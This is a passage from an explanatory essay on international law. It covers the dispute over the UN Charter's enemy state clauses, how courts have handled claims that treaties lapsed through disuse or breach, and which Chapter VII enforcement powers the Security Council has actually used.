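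### The "enemy state" clauses

The UN Charter mentions enemy states in Articles 53, 77 and 107. Article 53 defines them as states that were enemies of any Charter signatory during the Second World War. It forbids regional organisations to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation, except for measures against enemy states under Article 107 or under regional arrangements against a "renewal of aggressive policy". Article 107 preserves action against enemy states "taken or authorized as a result of that war" by the responsible governments. Article 77 allows the UN to place territory taken from them under international trusteeship. Chakraborty's *What is ‘enemy state’ in UN Charter, which Japan wants removed* reproduces the wording.

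Japan joined the UN in 1956, and Germany and Italy are also members. In 1995 the General Assembly recognised in a resolution that the enemy state clauses were obsolete and looked forward to their deletion. China voted in favour, no state voted against, and three abstained, including North Korea. At the 2005 World Summit, the members resolved without a vote to delete the references to enemy states.

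They never did so, and the words are still in the Charter. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

For years this seemed to matter only to Japan, as a question of national pride. In 2007 Kolb cited the clauses in passing as an example of desuetude, and wrote that states now all accepted that the clauses had ceased to apply to each former enemy once it joined the UN.

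### The dispute since 2025

On 7 November 2025 Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, said that an attack on Taiwan could create a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, which under Japanese law might allow its forces to fight in support of the United States. China regards Taiwan as its own territory. On 21 November its embassy in Tokyo posted on X about the enemy state clauses. According to CGTN's *Chinese embassy in Japan cites UN Enemy State Clauses in X post*, the embassy said that if a former Axis power returns to aggressive policies, the clauses allow the wartime victors, including China, to take military measures against it without going to the Security Council.

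Four days later, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, called the claim "contrary to the facts" and "totally unacceptable". Kyodo News' *China’s UN enemy-clause claim ‘unacceptable’* reports that Japan cited the 1995 resolution and China's vote for it.

The formal letters were more cautious than the post. On the day of the post, China's ambassador to the UN wrote to the Secretary-General that armed Japanese intervention over Taiwan would be aggression and that China would exercise its right of self-defence. The letter (Permanent Mission of China to the UN, *Letter dated 21 November 2025 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2025) relies on the Charter's ban on force and on the declarations that settled the war, and does not mention the enemy state clauses. Japan's reply of 24 November (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, *Japan's position on China's statement against Japan*,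 2025) does not mention them either. It describes Japan's defence policy as purely defensive and denies that Japan claims a right to use force where there has been no armed attack.

By 2026 China was openly defending the clauses. Global Times' *International community should jointly resist and stop dangerous moves* reports that in August China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, stressed their "binding force" and agreed with Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, who had told Japan to read Article 107 carefully. On 22 September Takaichi asked the General Assembly to delete the clauses. Six days later a Chinese envoy, Sun Lei, told the Assembly that they must stay and were still "extremely relevant", according to Xinhua's *UN Charter "enemy state clauses" should stay* (2026). A Japanese diplomat, Shigeru Umetsu, replied that China had supported both the 1995 resolution and the 2005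 decision. Jiji Press' *Japan Confronts China, N. Korea at U.N. over Enemy State Clauses* reports that North Korea then declared that Japan "remains an enemy state".

China's legal case begins with the text of the Charter. Global Times' *'Enemy state clauses' a mirror reflecting Tokyo's dangerous scheme* (2026) argues that the enemy state clauses remain in place until the members amend the Charter under Article 108. Kong (2025), in *UN Enemy States Clauses*, adds that the 1995 resolution has no legal force and that the clauses cannot be removed unless every permanent member agrees. Chinese officials and commentators also say that Japan accepted the whole Charter when it joined. Huang (2026), in *Reaffirming the "Enemy State Clauses" is essential*, expressly says that this included the enemy state clauses.

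Japan's case rests on what the members, including China, have said since. They called the clauses obsolete in 1995 and in 2005 resolved to delete them. Japan also presents itself as a peace-loving state with decades of good conduct, which implies that the danger the clauses addressed has gone. Its legal argument is that the members have agreed that the clauses no longer apply, and that deleting them would only tidy the text. Japan can add that a state should not call a provision obsolete when nothing is at stake and then invoke it in a dispute. Article 45 does not cover this situation, but the principle of good faith behind it gives Japan some support.

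### Have the clauses lapsed?

Disuse alone does not settle whether the UN Charter's enemy state clauses have ended. No state has used force against Japan under them since it joined the UN, but China reads them as meant for a return to aggression, which in its view had not happened. The clauses may also have been meant to deter aggression without being used. Shao (2026), in *Why does Japan want the "Enemy State Clauses" removed?*, describes them as a sword hanging over would-be aggressors, and Kolb accepts that some treaty rights have their effect simply by existing.

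The votes of 1995 and 2005 are much better evidence, because nearly every party addressed the status of the clauses directly. General Assembly resolutions do not normally bind states, as Kong says, but they can still record what states agree on. Article 108 also may not be the only way for members to set aside a provision. They have let practice depart from the Charter's wording before, notably on how the Security Council votes.

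China's best answer is that "obsolete" need not mean "ended". The Commission itself had treated obsolescence as a fact that may lead parties to end a treaty, and the members' plan to delete the clauses later suggests that they thought a further step was needed. Austria's experience supports the opposite view. Its State Treaty of 1955, which restored its independence after the war, contained military and aviation restrictions aimed at Germany. Around 1990 Austria proposed to treat them as obsolete, because it did not want to admit that it had broken them and was unsure that it could meet the strict conditions for changed circumstances. According to Kolb, the four powers behind the treaty accepted this, and the other parties' silence counted as acquiescence. No formal amendment was necessary. But those governments were agreeing that the restrictions had already lapsed, whereas the UN's members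 promised to delete their clauses later.

Whether the clauses still bind depends more on whether the members had given them up by 2005 than on the number of recent statements. If they had, China cannot restore the clauses by itself, because reviving a lapsed obligation takes a new agreement. If they had not, the objections of China, Russia and North Korea now make it practically impossible to show that all the parties have abandoned them. The record from 1995 to 2005 supports Japan's position, but the promise of a later amendment leaves some doubt.

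Even if the clauses are in force, they would probably allow China to do less than the embassy's message implied. A future war over Taiwan would hardly be action "as a result of" the Second World War. Article 53 exempts measures under regional arrangements against renewed aggression, but China's alliance with the Soviet Union, which named Japan as the danger, expired in 1980. China would have to rely on self-defence, as its ambassador did in the letter to the Secretary-General.

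## What have courts decided when a treaty was said to be dead?

Courts have nearly always rejected the argument that a treaty had ended because states broke it, neglected it or let its institutions disappear. They have been more willing to accept that years of neglect can change what a treaty requires. In one long-running dispute, the ICJ twice avoided deciding whether the treaty was in force.

### The dams on the Danube

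In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest to generate electricity, improve navigation and control floods. The main power station, at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia, would have a capacity of 720 megawatts, and a second at Nagymaros in Hungary would have 158. The treaty required the two states to share the costs and electricity equally and to run the works as a single system, and it had no exit clause.

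Work started in 1978, but the project drew intense criticism in Hungary. The Hungarian government suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October. Czechoslovakia then devised a substitute, Variant C, that would divert the river on Czechoslovak territory without Hungary's help. It started building in November 1991. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end six days later. Czechoslovakia dammed the river that October, and Variant C took 80 to 90 per cent of the water, mostly for Czechoslovakia's benefit, before returning it downstream. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up in 1993 and agreed with Hungary to take it to the ICJ.

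In *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice found against both sides. Hungary had no right to abandon its share of the work. Czechoslovakia could build Variant C, since it might still have stopped if the two governments had agreed, but it had no right to divert the Danube. Slovakia suggested that the diversion was a lawful countermeasure. The Court disagreed and held that the diversion was disproportionate, because Hungary had not lost its right to a fair share of the river by breaching the treaty.

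Hungary offered five grounds for ending the treaty, and the Court rejected them all. One was necessity, based on the environmental danger Hungary saw in the project. The Court said that necessity can excuse a state from performing a treaty but cannot end the treaty. The treaty may be "dormant" while the necessity lasts, and the duty to perform it returns afterwards.

Hungary also argued that performance had become impossible, because an environmentally sound joint investment no longer existed. But the treaty allowed the parties to renegotiate the balance between economic and environmental aims, and joint operation had failed in the first place because Hungary did not build most of its share. To show that circumstances had changed, Hungary pointed to the fall of communism, the project's shrinking profits and new environmental knowledge. The Court held that the political system had not been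 an essential basis of a treaty about energy, floods and shipping. It did not think profits had fallen far enough to transform the parties' obligations, or that advances in environmental knowledge had been completely unforeseen.

Hungary's complaint about Variant C failed largely because Hungary gave notice too early. Czechoslovakia did not break the treaty until it diverted the river, five months after the notice. Hungary had also provoked that breach by breaking the treaty first. New environmental law did not end the treaty either. The treaty already required the parties to protect water quality and nature, so they could apply the new standards within it.

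Hungary also argued that both states had repudiated the treaty by their conduct, and that a treaty between two states cannot survive that. Of its arguments, this came closest to desuetude. The Court held that "this reciprocal wrongful conduct did not bring the Treaty to an end". It feared setting a precedent that would let one state cast aside a treaty that both had carried out for years, at great cost, because both had later broken it. The two states could have ended the treaty by mutual consent, but Czechoslovakia had consistently objected to Hungary's attempt to terminate it. The ruling is therefore less of a guide to treaties that neither side has started to perform or that both have stopped defending.

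Four of the fifteen judges voted against the finding that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty. *Declaration of Judge Rezek* (Rezek, 1997), written by one of the four, argued that treaties get their force from the common will of the states that make them. In Rezek's view, both sides had already repudiated the treaty by the time Hungary sent its notice, so the notice formally ended a commitment that neither still held, and it hardly mattered who had broken the treaty first. A problem with this view is that a state could escape a treaty by breaking it, provoking the other party into a breach and then declaring the treaty over. It is also doubtful that Czechoslovakia had lost the will to carry out the project, since it went to such lengths to build a version of it alone. Rezek still thought that good faith required the two states to perform their remaining duties to each other, and he voted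 with the majority on most of the practical consequences.

Those consequences were rather different from what the treaty prescribed. The Nagymaros dam was meant to support running the power stations mainly at times of peak demand. Both sides had given up that plan, so the Court saw no point in building the dam. It also thought that ordering the demolition of Slovakia's new dam would be "out of touch with reality". It told the two states to negotiate in good faith on how to achieve the treaty's aims, and to run the existing works jointly unless they agreed otherwise. Each owed the other compensation, and the Court suggested that they cancel their claims. Philippe Sands, one of Hungary's lawyers, later remarked that the outcome was only loosely connected to the parties' arguments (Köböl-Benda, 2023, *Gabčikovo-Nagymaros Project Case Judgment*). The treaty was still in force, but the duty to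 build one of its two main dams had effectively ended.

The judgment did not end the dispute. In 1998 Slovakia asked for an additional judgment, saying Hungary was unwilling to carry out the first. The two governments resumed negotiations, and Slovakia withdrew the request in 2017. The International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (2017) notes that both reserved the right to return to the Court.

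### Duties that outlived the League of Nations

In 1920, South Africa accepted a mandate from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, to govern South West Africa, a former German colony that is now Namibia. The League supervised the mandate, which required South Africa to promote the inhabitants' welfare, report to the League and forward the inhabitants' petitions. The League dissolved in 1946. According to *South West Africa And The International Court* (2023), South Africa insisted that the mandate had lapsed with the League, and that it had no obligation to put the territory under UN trusteeship instead.

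The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which does not bind states in the way a judgment does. The Court's *International Status of South West Africa* summarises its 1950 reply, which was that the end of the League and its supervisory machinery had not ended the mandate. South Africa's duties to the inhabitants did not depend on the League's existence, and the need for them remained. The Court also pointed out that South Africa's right to govern the territory came from the same mandate and would have lapsed with it, so South Africa could not keep its powers while dropping its duties.

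Refworld's *South-West Africa Cases; Advisory Opinion Concerning the International Status* reports that the judges held unanimously that the territory was still under the mandate. By twelve votes to two, they held that South Africa must continue to report and forward petitions, now under the UN's supervision. The two dissenters, Arnold McNair and John Read, accepted that the mandate survived but not that the UN had inherited the League's supervisory role. Their objection was serious, because a duty can outlast its supervisor without anyone else acquiring the right to take over. The Court did agree with South Africa that trusteeship was voluntary.

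South Africa refused to accept UN supervision of its mandate over Namibia. Ethiopia and Liberia sued, but in 1966 the International Court of Justice dismissed their claims because they had no legal right of their own in the matter. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Jessup* pointed out that the Court had never departed, in three advisory opinions and an earlier judgment, from its view that the mandate survived. Later that year the General Assembly revoked the mandate because of South Africa's breaches, and the Court's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* upheld the revocation. The breaches helped end the mandate, but only because the UN chose to act on them. South Africa could not escape its obligations by breaching them, though it stayed in Namibia until 1990.

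### The General Act of 1928

The General Act also outlasted the League. Its parties, about twenty states, had agreed to settle disputes by conciliation, arbitration or a case before the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor. Under the ICJ's Statute, disputes that a treaty in force refers to the old court now go to the ICJ. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand relied on this rule to sue France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific.

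France replied by letter that the Act had lapsed through disuse (desuetude). It argued that the Act had been part of the League's system of collective security, and that the UN had found it necessary to produce a revised version in 1949. France also observed that since 1940 states had been adding tighter limits to their other acceptances of the Court's jurisdiction without changing their very broad commitments under the Act. In France's view, they would hardly have done this if they had thought the Act still bound them.

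The majority never ruled on the argument. In 1974 the Court held that the case no longer had any object, because France had announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. Four judges dissented, among them Onyeama, Dillard and the International Law Commission's former rapporteur, Waldock. They thought the Court should have gone on to decide the case. Their *Joint Dissenting Opinion* adopted the Commission's view that disuse matters only as evidence of consent to end the treaty, and found no such consent in the parties' conduct.

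Several Scandinavian governments had described the Act as in force when they discussed the revised version. Canada, Finland, Sweden and Australia had included it in official treaty lists between 1966 and 1971. The most damaging evidence was France's own claim to the ICJ, in a 1950s dispute with Norway over loans, that Norway was violating the Act by refusing arbitration. France now said that it would have based the Court's jurisdiction in that case on the Act if it had thought the Act was valid. The dissenters offered a better explanation for why France hadn't done so, which was that the Act let a state insist that its own courts deal with a dispute first, and the French bondholders had not gone to the Norwegian courts.

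Onyeama and his colleagues gave little weight to the many years in which the UN had received no new accession or other notice about the Act, because treaties often remain in force for long periods with no change in membership. They also gave little weight to states' preference not to join the revised Act, which would have committed them to a much wider group of countries. Treaty lists are fairly weak evidence too, since officials can keep copying an old entry out of habit. France's own pleadings are much harder to dismiss. The opinion is not a ruling, but the majority did not contradict it, and it shows in unusual detail how judges might test a claim of desuetude.

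The question came up again in 1976, when Greece relied on the Act to sue Turkey over rights to the seabed in the Aegean. Turkey said the Act was no longer in force and noted that Greece had never mentioned it during their negotiations. By then France and Britain had formally withdrawn in case the Act still bound them, and India had said it had not been a party since independence. The International Court of Justice (1978) observed that many other parties had neither withdrawn nor expressed doubt that the Act was still in force.

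The Court again left the Act's status open, partly because a ruling on it could affect states that were not in the case. The Court also did not need to settle that question to decide the case. Greece had joined the Act with a reservation that excluded disputes about Greece's territorial status, and Turkey could rely on the same reservation. The Court held that the reservation covered the dispute, so it had no jurisdiction even if the Act was in force. In an opinion published with the judgment (International Court of Justice, 1978), one judge objected that the reservation would have no effect if the Act had ended. That is true, but Greece would then have had no basis for suing under the Act.

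*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Stassinopoulos* noted that France and Britain had taken care to withdraw. This was sensible, because a government that believes a treaty has lapsed loses little by also withdrawing and avoids having to prove desuetude in court.

### A friendship treaty between enemies

The United States and Iran made a Treaty of Amity in 1955, when they were allies. It opens with a promise of "firm and enduring peace and sincere friendship". Its more practical articles protect trade and each country's citizens and companies, and one clause lets either state take disputes about the treaty to the ICJ.

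The treaty remained in force after Iran's 1979 revolution ended the friendship between the two countries. When militants held American diplomats and other citizens hostage in Tehran that November, the United States sued Iran, partly under the treaty. The Court held in 1980 that the treaty's provisions still applied, although the break in diplomatic relations had made it harder to operate. The Court also said that such a treaty matters most when difficulties arise.

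Iran later used the treaty against the United States. In 1992 it sued over American attacks on its oil platforms, and neither government disputed that the treaty was in force. Iran lost its claim for compensation in 2003, when the Court found that the attacks had not interfered with trade protected by the treaty. Iran brought two more cases, in 2016 over the seizure of Iranian assets and in 2018 over the return of American sanctions.

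The United States gave notice to end the treaty in October 2018, on the day the Court ordered it to ease some of the sanctions. Nearly forty years of hostility had not ended the treaty, and the United States had to use the exit clause to leave it. The notice took a year to take effect and did not end the cases already before the Court. In 2023 the Court found that the United States had breached the treaty in its treatment of some Iranian companies and owed compensation.

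### When the other side has broken the rule too

A domestic court faced a simpler version of the problem in *Charlton v. Kelly* (1913). Italy had asked the United States to extradite Porter Charlton, an American accused of murder in Italy. Their extradition treaty covered "persons", but Italy refused to hand over its own citizens and had passed a law against it. Charlton argued that Italy's conduct had ended the United States' obligation under the treaty to surrender its citizens.

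The U.S. Supreme Court held that a breach by Italy could make its extradition treaty with the United States voidable but not void. The United States could denounce the treaty because of the breach, or waive the breach and leave the treaty in force. The U.S. government had chosen to keep it in force, so the courts had to enforce the duty to surrender Charlton. The United States would therefore hand over its citizens while Italy kept its own, but whether to accept that was the U.S. government's decision to make, not Charlton's.

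In 1946, the international tribunal at Nuremberg applied a wartime rule that both sides had violated. A 1936 protocol required submarines to put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking it, and prosecutors accused Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, of breaking it. In the First World War, both sides had declared zones where they would sink ships on sight. The tribunal noted that the states that drafted the protocol knew this and still made no exception for such zones. It found that Dönitz had violated the protocol by ordering submarines to sink neutral ships without warning in such zones.

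But the tribunal did not base Dönitz's sentence on these breaches. It cited a 1940 British order to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Norway and Denmark, and a statement by Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American Pacific Fleet, that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan from its first day in the war. Dönitz received ten years for other crimes. The tribunal also declined to convict him over attacks on British merchant ships, because Britain had armed them and brought them into its naval intelligence network. Wartime practice therefore limited which ships the protocol protected and affected the punishment, but it did not abolish the rule.

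### Has any court accepted desuetude?

The Austrian judgment of 1973 that Kolb found is the only clear example here of a court applying desuetude to a treaty. Rezek's declaration supports a similar result, but it was a minority view and relies on repudiation by both sides rather than long disuse.

This record probably makes treaties look a little more durable than they are, because states seldom litigate over a treaty that all of them have abandoned. In ICJ cases, one government is usually relying on the treaty, which is evidence that not every party has given it up. The cases provide much less evidence about treaties that no government defends. Those are more likely to come before national courts, where a private person may rely on a treaty that both governments have forgotten.

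In the cases that courts do decide, one party's objection has counted for more than the number of breaches. Czechoslovakia's objection helped keep the Danube treaty in force even though it had also broken the treaty. In the cod example, if Alba kept objecting while both states exceeded the limit, a court would probably order both to pay compensation for their breaches. It might also accept that some duties no longer served any purpose, as the ICJ did with the dam at Nagymaros.

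### The duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament

Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known example of a neglected duty that judges have affirmed. Under the treaty, most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In Article VI, all parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, undertake to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. More than half a century later, all five still have nuclear weapons and are not negotiating with one another to eliminate them.

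In the 1990s the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The judges split badly on that question in their 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. But they agreed unanimously, as FUNAG's *A obrigação universal de desarmamento nuclear* emphasises, that states have an obligation to negotiate nuclear disarmament. The Court said that states must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion. A nuclear power has some room to dispute that reading, because Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not clearly require so much and the General Assembly had not asked about disarmament. It has much less room to argue that the duty has disappeared, since the nuclear powers themselves joined in an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals at a review conference in 2000.

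In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, tried to enforce the duty by bringing claims against all nine states with nuclear weapons. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, so only those cases went ahead. India and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, so the Marshall Islands argued that customary law imposed the same duty on them.

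In 2016 the Court declined to hear any of the three cases. It held that no legal dispute existed when the Marshall Islands filed its claims, because the other governments could not have known that it was specifically accusing them of a breach. The Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico that nuclear-armed states were failing in their legal obligations, but the Court found this statement too general, and Britain had not attended. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, so the President's casting vote decided it.

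The dissenters objected that the Court had set too high a threshold, since the parties' disagreement was plain by the time they argued the case. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade's dissent from the British judgment (International Court of Justice, 2016) also reviewed the General Assembly resolutions that followed up the 1996 opinion from that year until 2015. Such resolutions make it very difficult to claim that all the parties have let Article VI lapse, even though they do not make any state disarm.

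The Marshall Islands could in principle have notified Britain of its complaint and sued again. But in February 2017 Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction, and it now excludes claims about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear powers in the treaty also consent to jurisdiction and take part in the case. Britain is still a party to the treaty and bound by Article VI.

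## Which of the UN Charter's enforcement powers have been used?

The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions many times and has repeatedly authorised states to use force, but it has never had the troops that the Charter provides for. It has never ordered a state to comply with a judgment of the ICJ, and the UN has never expelled a member. Most of the unused provisions are powers, which the Council may leave unused without breaking any law. Only the few that are duties raise the question of whether an unused provision still binds.

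### How Chapter VII was meant to work

Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter sets out the Security Council's powers to deal with threats to peace. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two years. Under Article 39, the Council first determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting off trade, transport or diplomatic relations. If it thinks these would be inadequate, Article 42 allows it to take military action by air, sea or land.

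To give the Council forces, all members undertook in Article 43 to make troops, facilities and rights of passage available when it called for them. Special agreements would set the number of troops and their readiness. Article 47 created a Military Staff Committee of the permanent members' chiefs of staff to provide strategic direction. A state outside the Council would take part in decisions about the use of its own troops. Until enough agreements were in place, the five permanent members were to consult on joint action under Article 106.

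Under Article 25, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 makes Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties. If the Council bans arms sales to a country, members must stop selling to it, even if they have promised deliveries under a treaty. But the Council can also recommend or authorise action without obliging anyone to act. In its 1971 opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia, *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)*, the ICJ held that Article 25 also covers decisions outside Chapter VII, and that each resolution's wording must be examined to determine whether the Council meant to bind members.

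The Charter's verbs usually show whether a provision grants a power or imposes a duty. The Council "may" impose sanctions or use force, while members "undertake" to supply troops and "agree" to carry out the Council's decisions. Article 39 is less clear, because the Council "shall determine" whether a threat exists, which sounds like a duty, but the Charter does not define a threat and leaves the judgment to the Council.

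### The army that never formed

In February 1946 the Council asked the Military Staff Committee to work out how to apply Article 43. *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter* (Levin 2024) describes how the effort failed. When the Committee reported in April 1947, its members had agreed on 25 of 41 draft articles but not on how much each state should contribute. The Soviet Union wanted contributions that were equal in strength and composition, because it feared that anything else would favour its Western rivals. The other four members wanted "comparable" contributions, with each state supplying what it was best able to. The Americans argued that smaller states could never match the great powers and would end up contributing less than they could. The Soviet Union also feared that troops stationed at overseas bases would encircle it.

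The Council never settled the matter. The end of the Cold War briefly revived the idea, and Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali proposed negotiating the agreements. Russia was the most eager of the permanent members, but the United States and Britain were reluctant. According to the United Nations record of its own practice, the Council kept the item on its official list of pending business until 1997, then deleted it without having discussed it at a formal meeting for at least twelve years.

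The Military Staff Committee still meets, but it has no forces to direct. It met 33 times in 2023. In the 1990s an Australian diplomat complained that the committee's account of its activities repeated the previous year's word for word. It has since taken on a modest role advising on peacekeeping, and in 2012 it gave the Security Council written advice on expanding support for an African Union mission in Somalia.

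Levin concludes that Articles 43 to 47 are probably still in force. Members have not consulted one another about ending them, and Levin found no state claiming that they had lapsed. Members also rejected a 2004 proposal to abolish the Committee. The best argument against this conclusion is that the Council has relied on volunteers for decades, which might amount to a tacit agreement to give up the original scheme. Levin replies that the African Union set up a standby force on the Charter's model and still sends improvised coalitions, so a formal scheme and improvised forces can coexist. That comparison is weak evidence of what the UN's members intended. Cold War rivalry and governments' reluctance to hand over command of their soldiers are better answers, because they explain the disuse without assuming that anyone thought the duty had ended.

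It is harder to say whether anyone has broken Article 43. A state has no troops to supply until it has an agreement, and the agreements are to be negotiated "as soon as possible on the initiative of the Security Council". A delay of eighty years is hard to reconcile with that wording. But the Council is an organ of the UN, not a party to the Charter, so its inaction is not easily treated as a breach by a party under treaty law. Levin mentions the possible reply that the states on the Council are themselves responsible for blocking the talks. This argument is reasonable, but it would be difficult to decide which states to blame, since each could say that the others had refused its offer.

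### Coalitions of the willing

The Council has no troops of its own, so it authorises willing states to fight. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council followed the steps of Chapter VII almost in order. It found a breach of the peace, banned trade with Iraq and let navies enforce the ban. In November, it adopted Resolution 678, which authorised states working with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq did not withdraw by 15 January 1991. In its earlier resolution on naval enforcement, the Council had asked states to use the Military Staff Committee where appropriate. Resolution 678 did not mention the Committee, and the United States opposed putting the coalition under its command.

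In March 2011 the Council similarly authorised states to protect civilians in Libya. Russia and China, which had abstained, later complained that the NATO-led coalition had gone on to help overthrow the government. The Council had no commander of its own who could restrain the coalition.

The legal basis for such operations is fairly secure. Article 42 does not limit the Council to troops pledged under Article 43, and Article 48 lets it decide whether all members or only some will carry out its decisions. A minority of scholars think the coalitions act in collective self-defence. That could explain the operation in Kuwait, which was under attack and had asked for help, but not the one in Libya, where the coalition fought the country's own government.

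Levin counts only three full enforcement operations, in Korea, Kuwait and Libya. The count is higher if it includes the multinational forces that the Council authorised in the 1990s, such as those in Somalia, Haiti and East Timor. The Council still authorises such forces. Its resolution of 29 September 2026, listed in Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Resolutions*, extended until March 2027 the mandate of a multinational force fighting gangs in Haiti.

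Because volunteers replaced the pledged forces, the Council cannot order any state to send soldiers, and a victim gets help only if a capable state wants to give it. Contributors have also never received the right, promised in Article 44, to take part in the Council's decisions about using their troops. In July 2024, none of the seven largest contributors to UN peacekeeping had a seat on the Council.

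### Who pays for forces the Charter did not foresee

The gap left by Article 43 came before the ICJ in a dispute over peacekeeping costs. The UN had sent peacekeepers to Egypt in 1956 and to the Congo in 1960, and several members, including the Soviet Union and France, refused to pay their share. One argument for refusing was that only agreements under Article 43 could settle how military forces were paid for, so the General Assembly could not bill members for them.

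In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the Court rejected this argument by nine votes to five and held that the costs were expenses of the organisation, which the Assembly can divide among its members. It reasoned that Article 43 concerns enforcement action against a state, which neither operation was, and that even if the article did apply, an agreement under it might have left the UN to pay some of the costs. The Court also rejected the idea that the Council was powerless in an emergency without these agreements.

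The Court treated the missing agreements as a gap that the UN may work around, and did not suggest that Article 43 had lapsed. Its opinion is weaker support for operations like the one in Kuwait, because it relied on the difference between peacekeeping and enforcement. The Court also did not identify which article allows peacekeeping. As Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld is said to have placed peacekeeping in "Chapter Six and a Half", between the peaceful settlement of disputes and the use of force.

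The Soviet Union and France still did not pay, which led to the most serious test of Article 19. Under that article, a member that owes two full years' contributions "shall have no vote" in the Assembly, unless the Assembly accepts that it fell behind for reasons beyond its control. By 1964 the Soviet Union owed that much. The United States demanded that the Soviet Union lose its vote, and the Soviet Union threatened to leave the UN. The Assembly got through its session by taking almost no votes. In August 1965 the United States dropped its demand, but reserved the right to withhold its own payments when it had strong reasons.

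Article 19 is still in use. Smaller states regularly lose their votes over unpaid dues, as Venezuela has several times. The rule's wording is mandatory, and members apply it routinely except when the debtor is powerful enough to wreck the organisation.

### How often the Council acts, and how often a veto stops it

During the Cold War, the Council imposed mandatory sanctions on only two targets, with measures against the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia from 1966 and an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023) traces the rapid growth of sanctions in the 1990s and the later turn away from comprehensive embargoes, which had hurt civilians badly. Every sanctions regime set up since 2004 has targeted particular people, groups or goods. The United Nations (2023) had counted 31 regimes in all by April 2023 and now lists 14 as current.

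States disagree about whether UN sanctions on Iran are in force. In 2015 the Security Council lifted earlier sanctions as part of a deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme. It also set up a "snapback" procedure, under which the sanctions would return if a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but here it could veto the resolution needed to stop them returning. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025. According to the UN Secretariat, the sanctions returned on 27 September.

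Russia and China say that the snapback did not take effect and that the sanctions are therefore not in force. Neither argues that states may ignore sanctions the Council has imposed. United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* reports that in June 2026 the two countries tried to prevent a meeting on the subject and lost by eleven votes to two.

The Council had adopted 2,829 resolutions by the end of September 2026, but nobody can give an exact count of how often it has used each article of Chapter VII, because its resolutions often do not name one. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* quotes Leland Goodrich and Anne Simons complaining of this difficulty in 1969. The 1950 resolution on Korea, for instance, cites no provision, and the resolutions on Kuwait and Libya cite only Chapter VII as a whole.

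By the end of 2025, permanent members of the Security Council had cast 320 vetoes against 264 draft resolutions and amendments. These figures come from *Living with the Veto* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

| Permanent member | Vetoes to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 155 |
| United States | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 |
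| China | 21 |
| France | 18 |
| Not officially attributed | 2 |

Of the Soviet Union's 96 Cold War vetoes, 37 only blocked countries from joining the UN. Britain and France have not cast a veto since December 1989. The 1990s had the fewest vetoed drafts of any decade, with ten. Between 2015 and 2024 there were 37, many of them about the war in Syria. In 2025 there were four vetoes, the lowest number since 2021. Veto counts leave out drafts that governments abandoned or weakened because they expected a veto, and nobody has a reliable record of those.

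Because the veto is a power, most campaigns against it have asked for voluntary restraint. France and Mexico have proposed that permanent members suspend it in cases of mass atrocity. 107 states support that proposal, and 130 have joined a code of conduct with a similar aim, though France and Britain are the only permanent members that back the code. Some lawyers argue that a veto that shields genocide or crimes against humanity is already unlawful. Others doubt this, pointing out that when world leaders accepted a responsibility to protect populations in 2005, they took care not to give the Council a legal duty to act. The popularity of voluntary pledges also suggests that many governments do not think they can rely on an existing rule.

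### Powers against members who defy the UN

Under Article 94, each member undertakes to comply with ICJ judgments in any case to which it is a party. If it doesn't comply, the other party may go to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary," recommend or order measures to enforce the judgment.

In June 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by supporting the contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. In October Nicaragua invoked Article 94 in the Security Council. Eleven members voted for a draft resolution calling for full and immediate compliance, three abstained, and the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly then voted by a large majority to call for compliance, but the vote had no practical effect. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim for compensation.

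The American veto was lawful under the Charter's wording, even though it let the losing party block enforcement of the judgment. The United States still had to comply, because that duty comes from Article 94(1) and does not depend on what the Council does under Article 94(2). Nicaragua finally removed the practical issue by waiving compensation.

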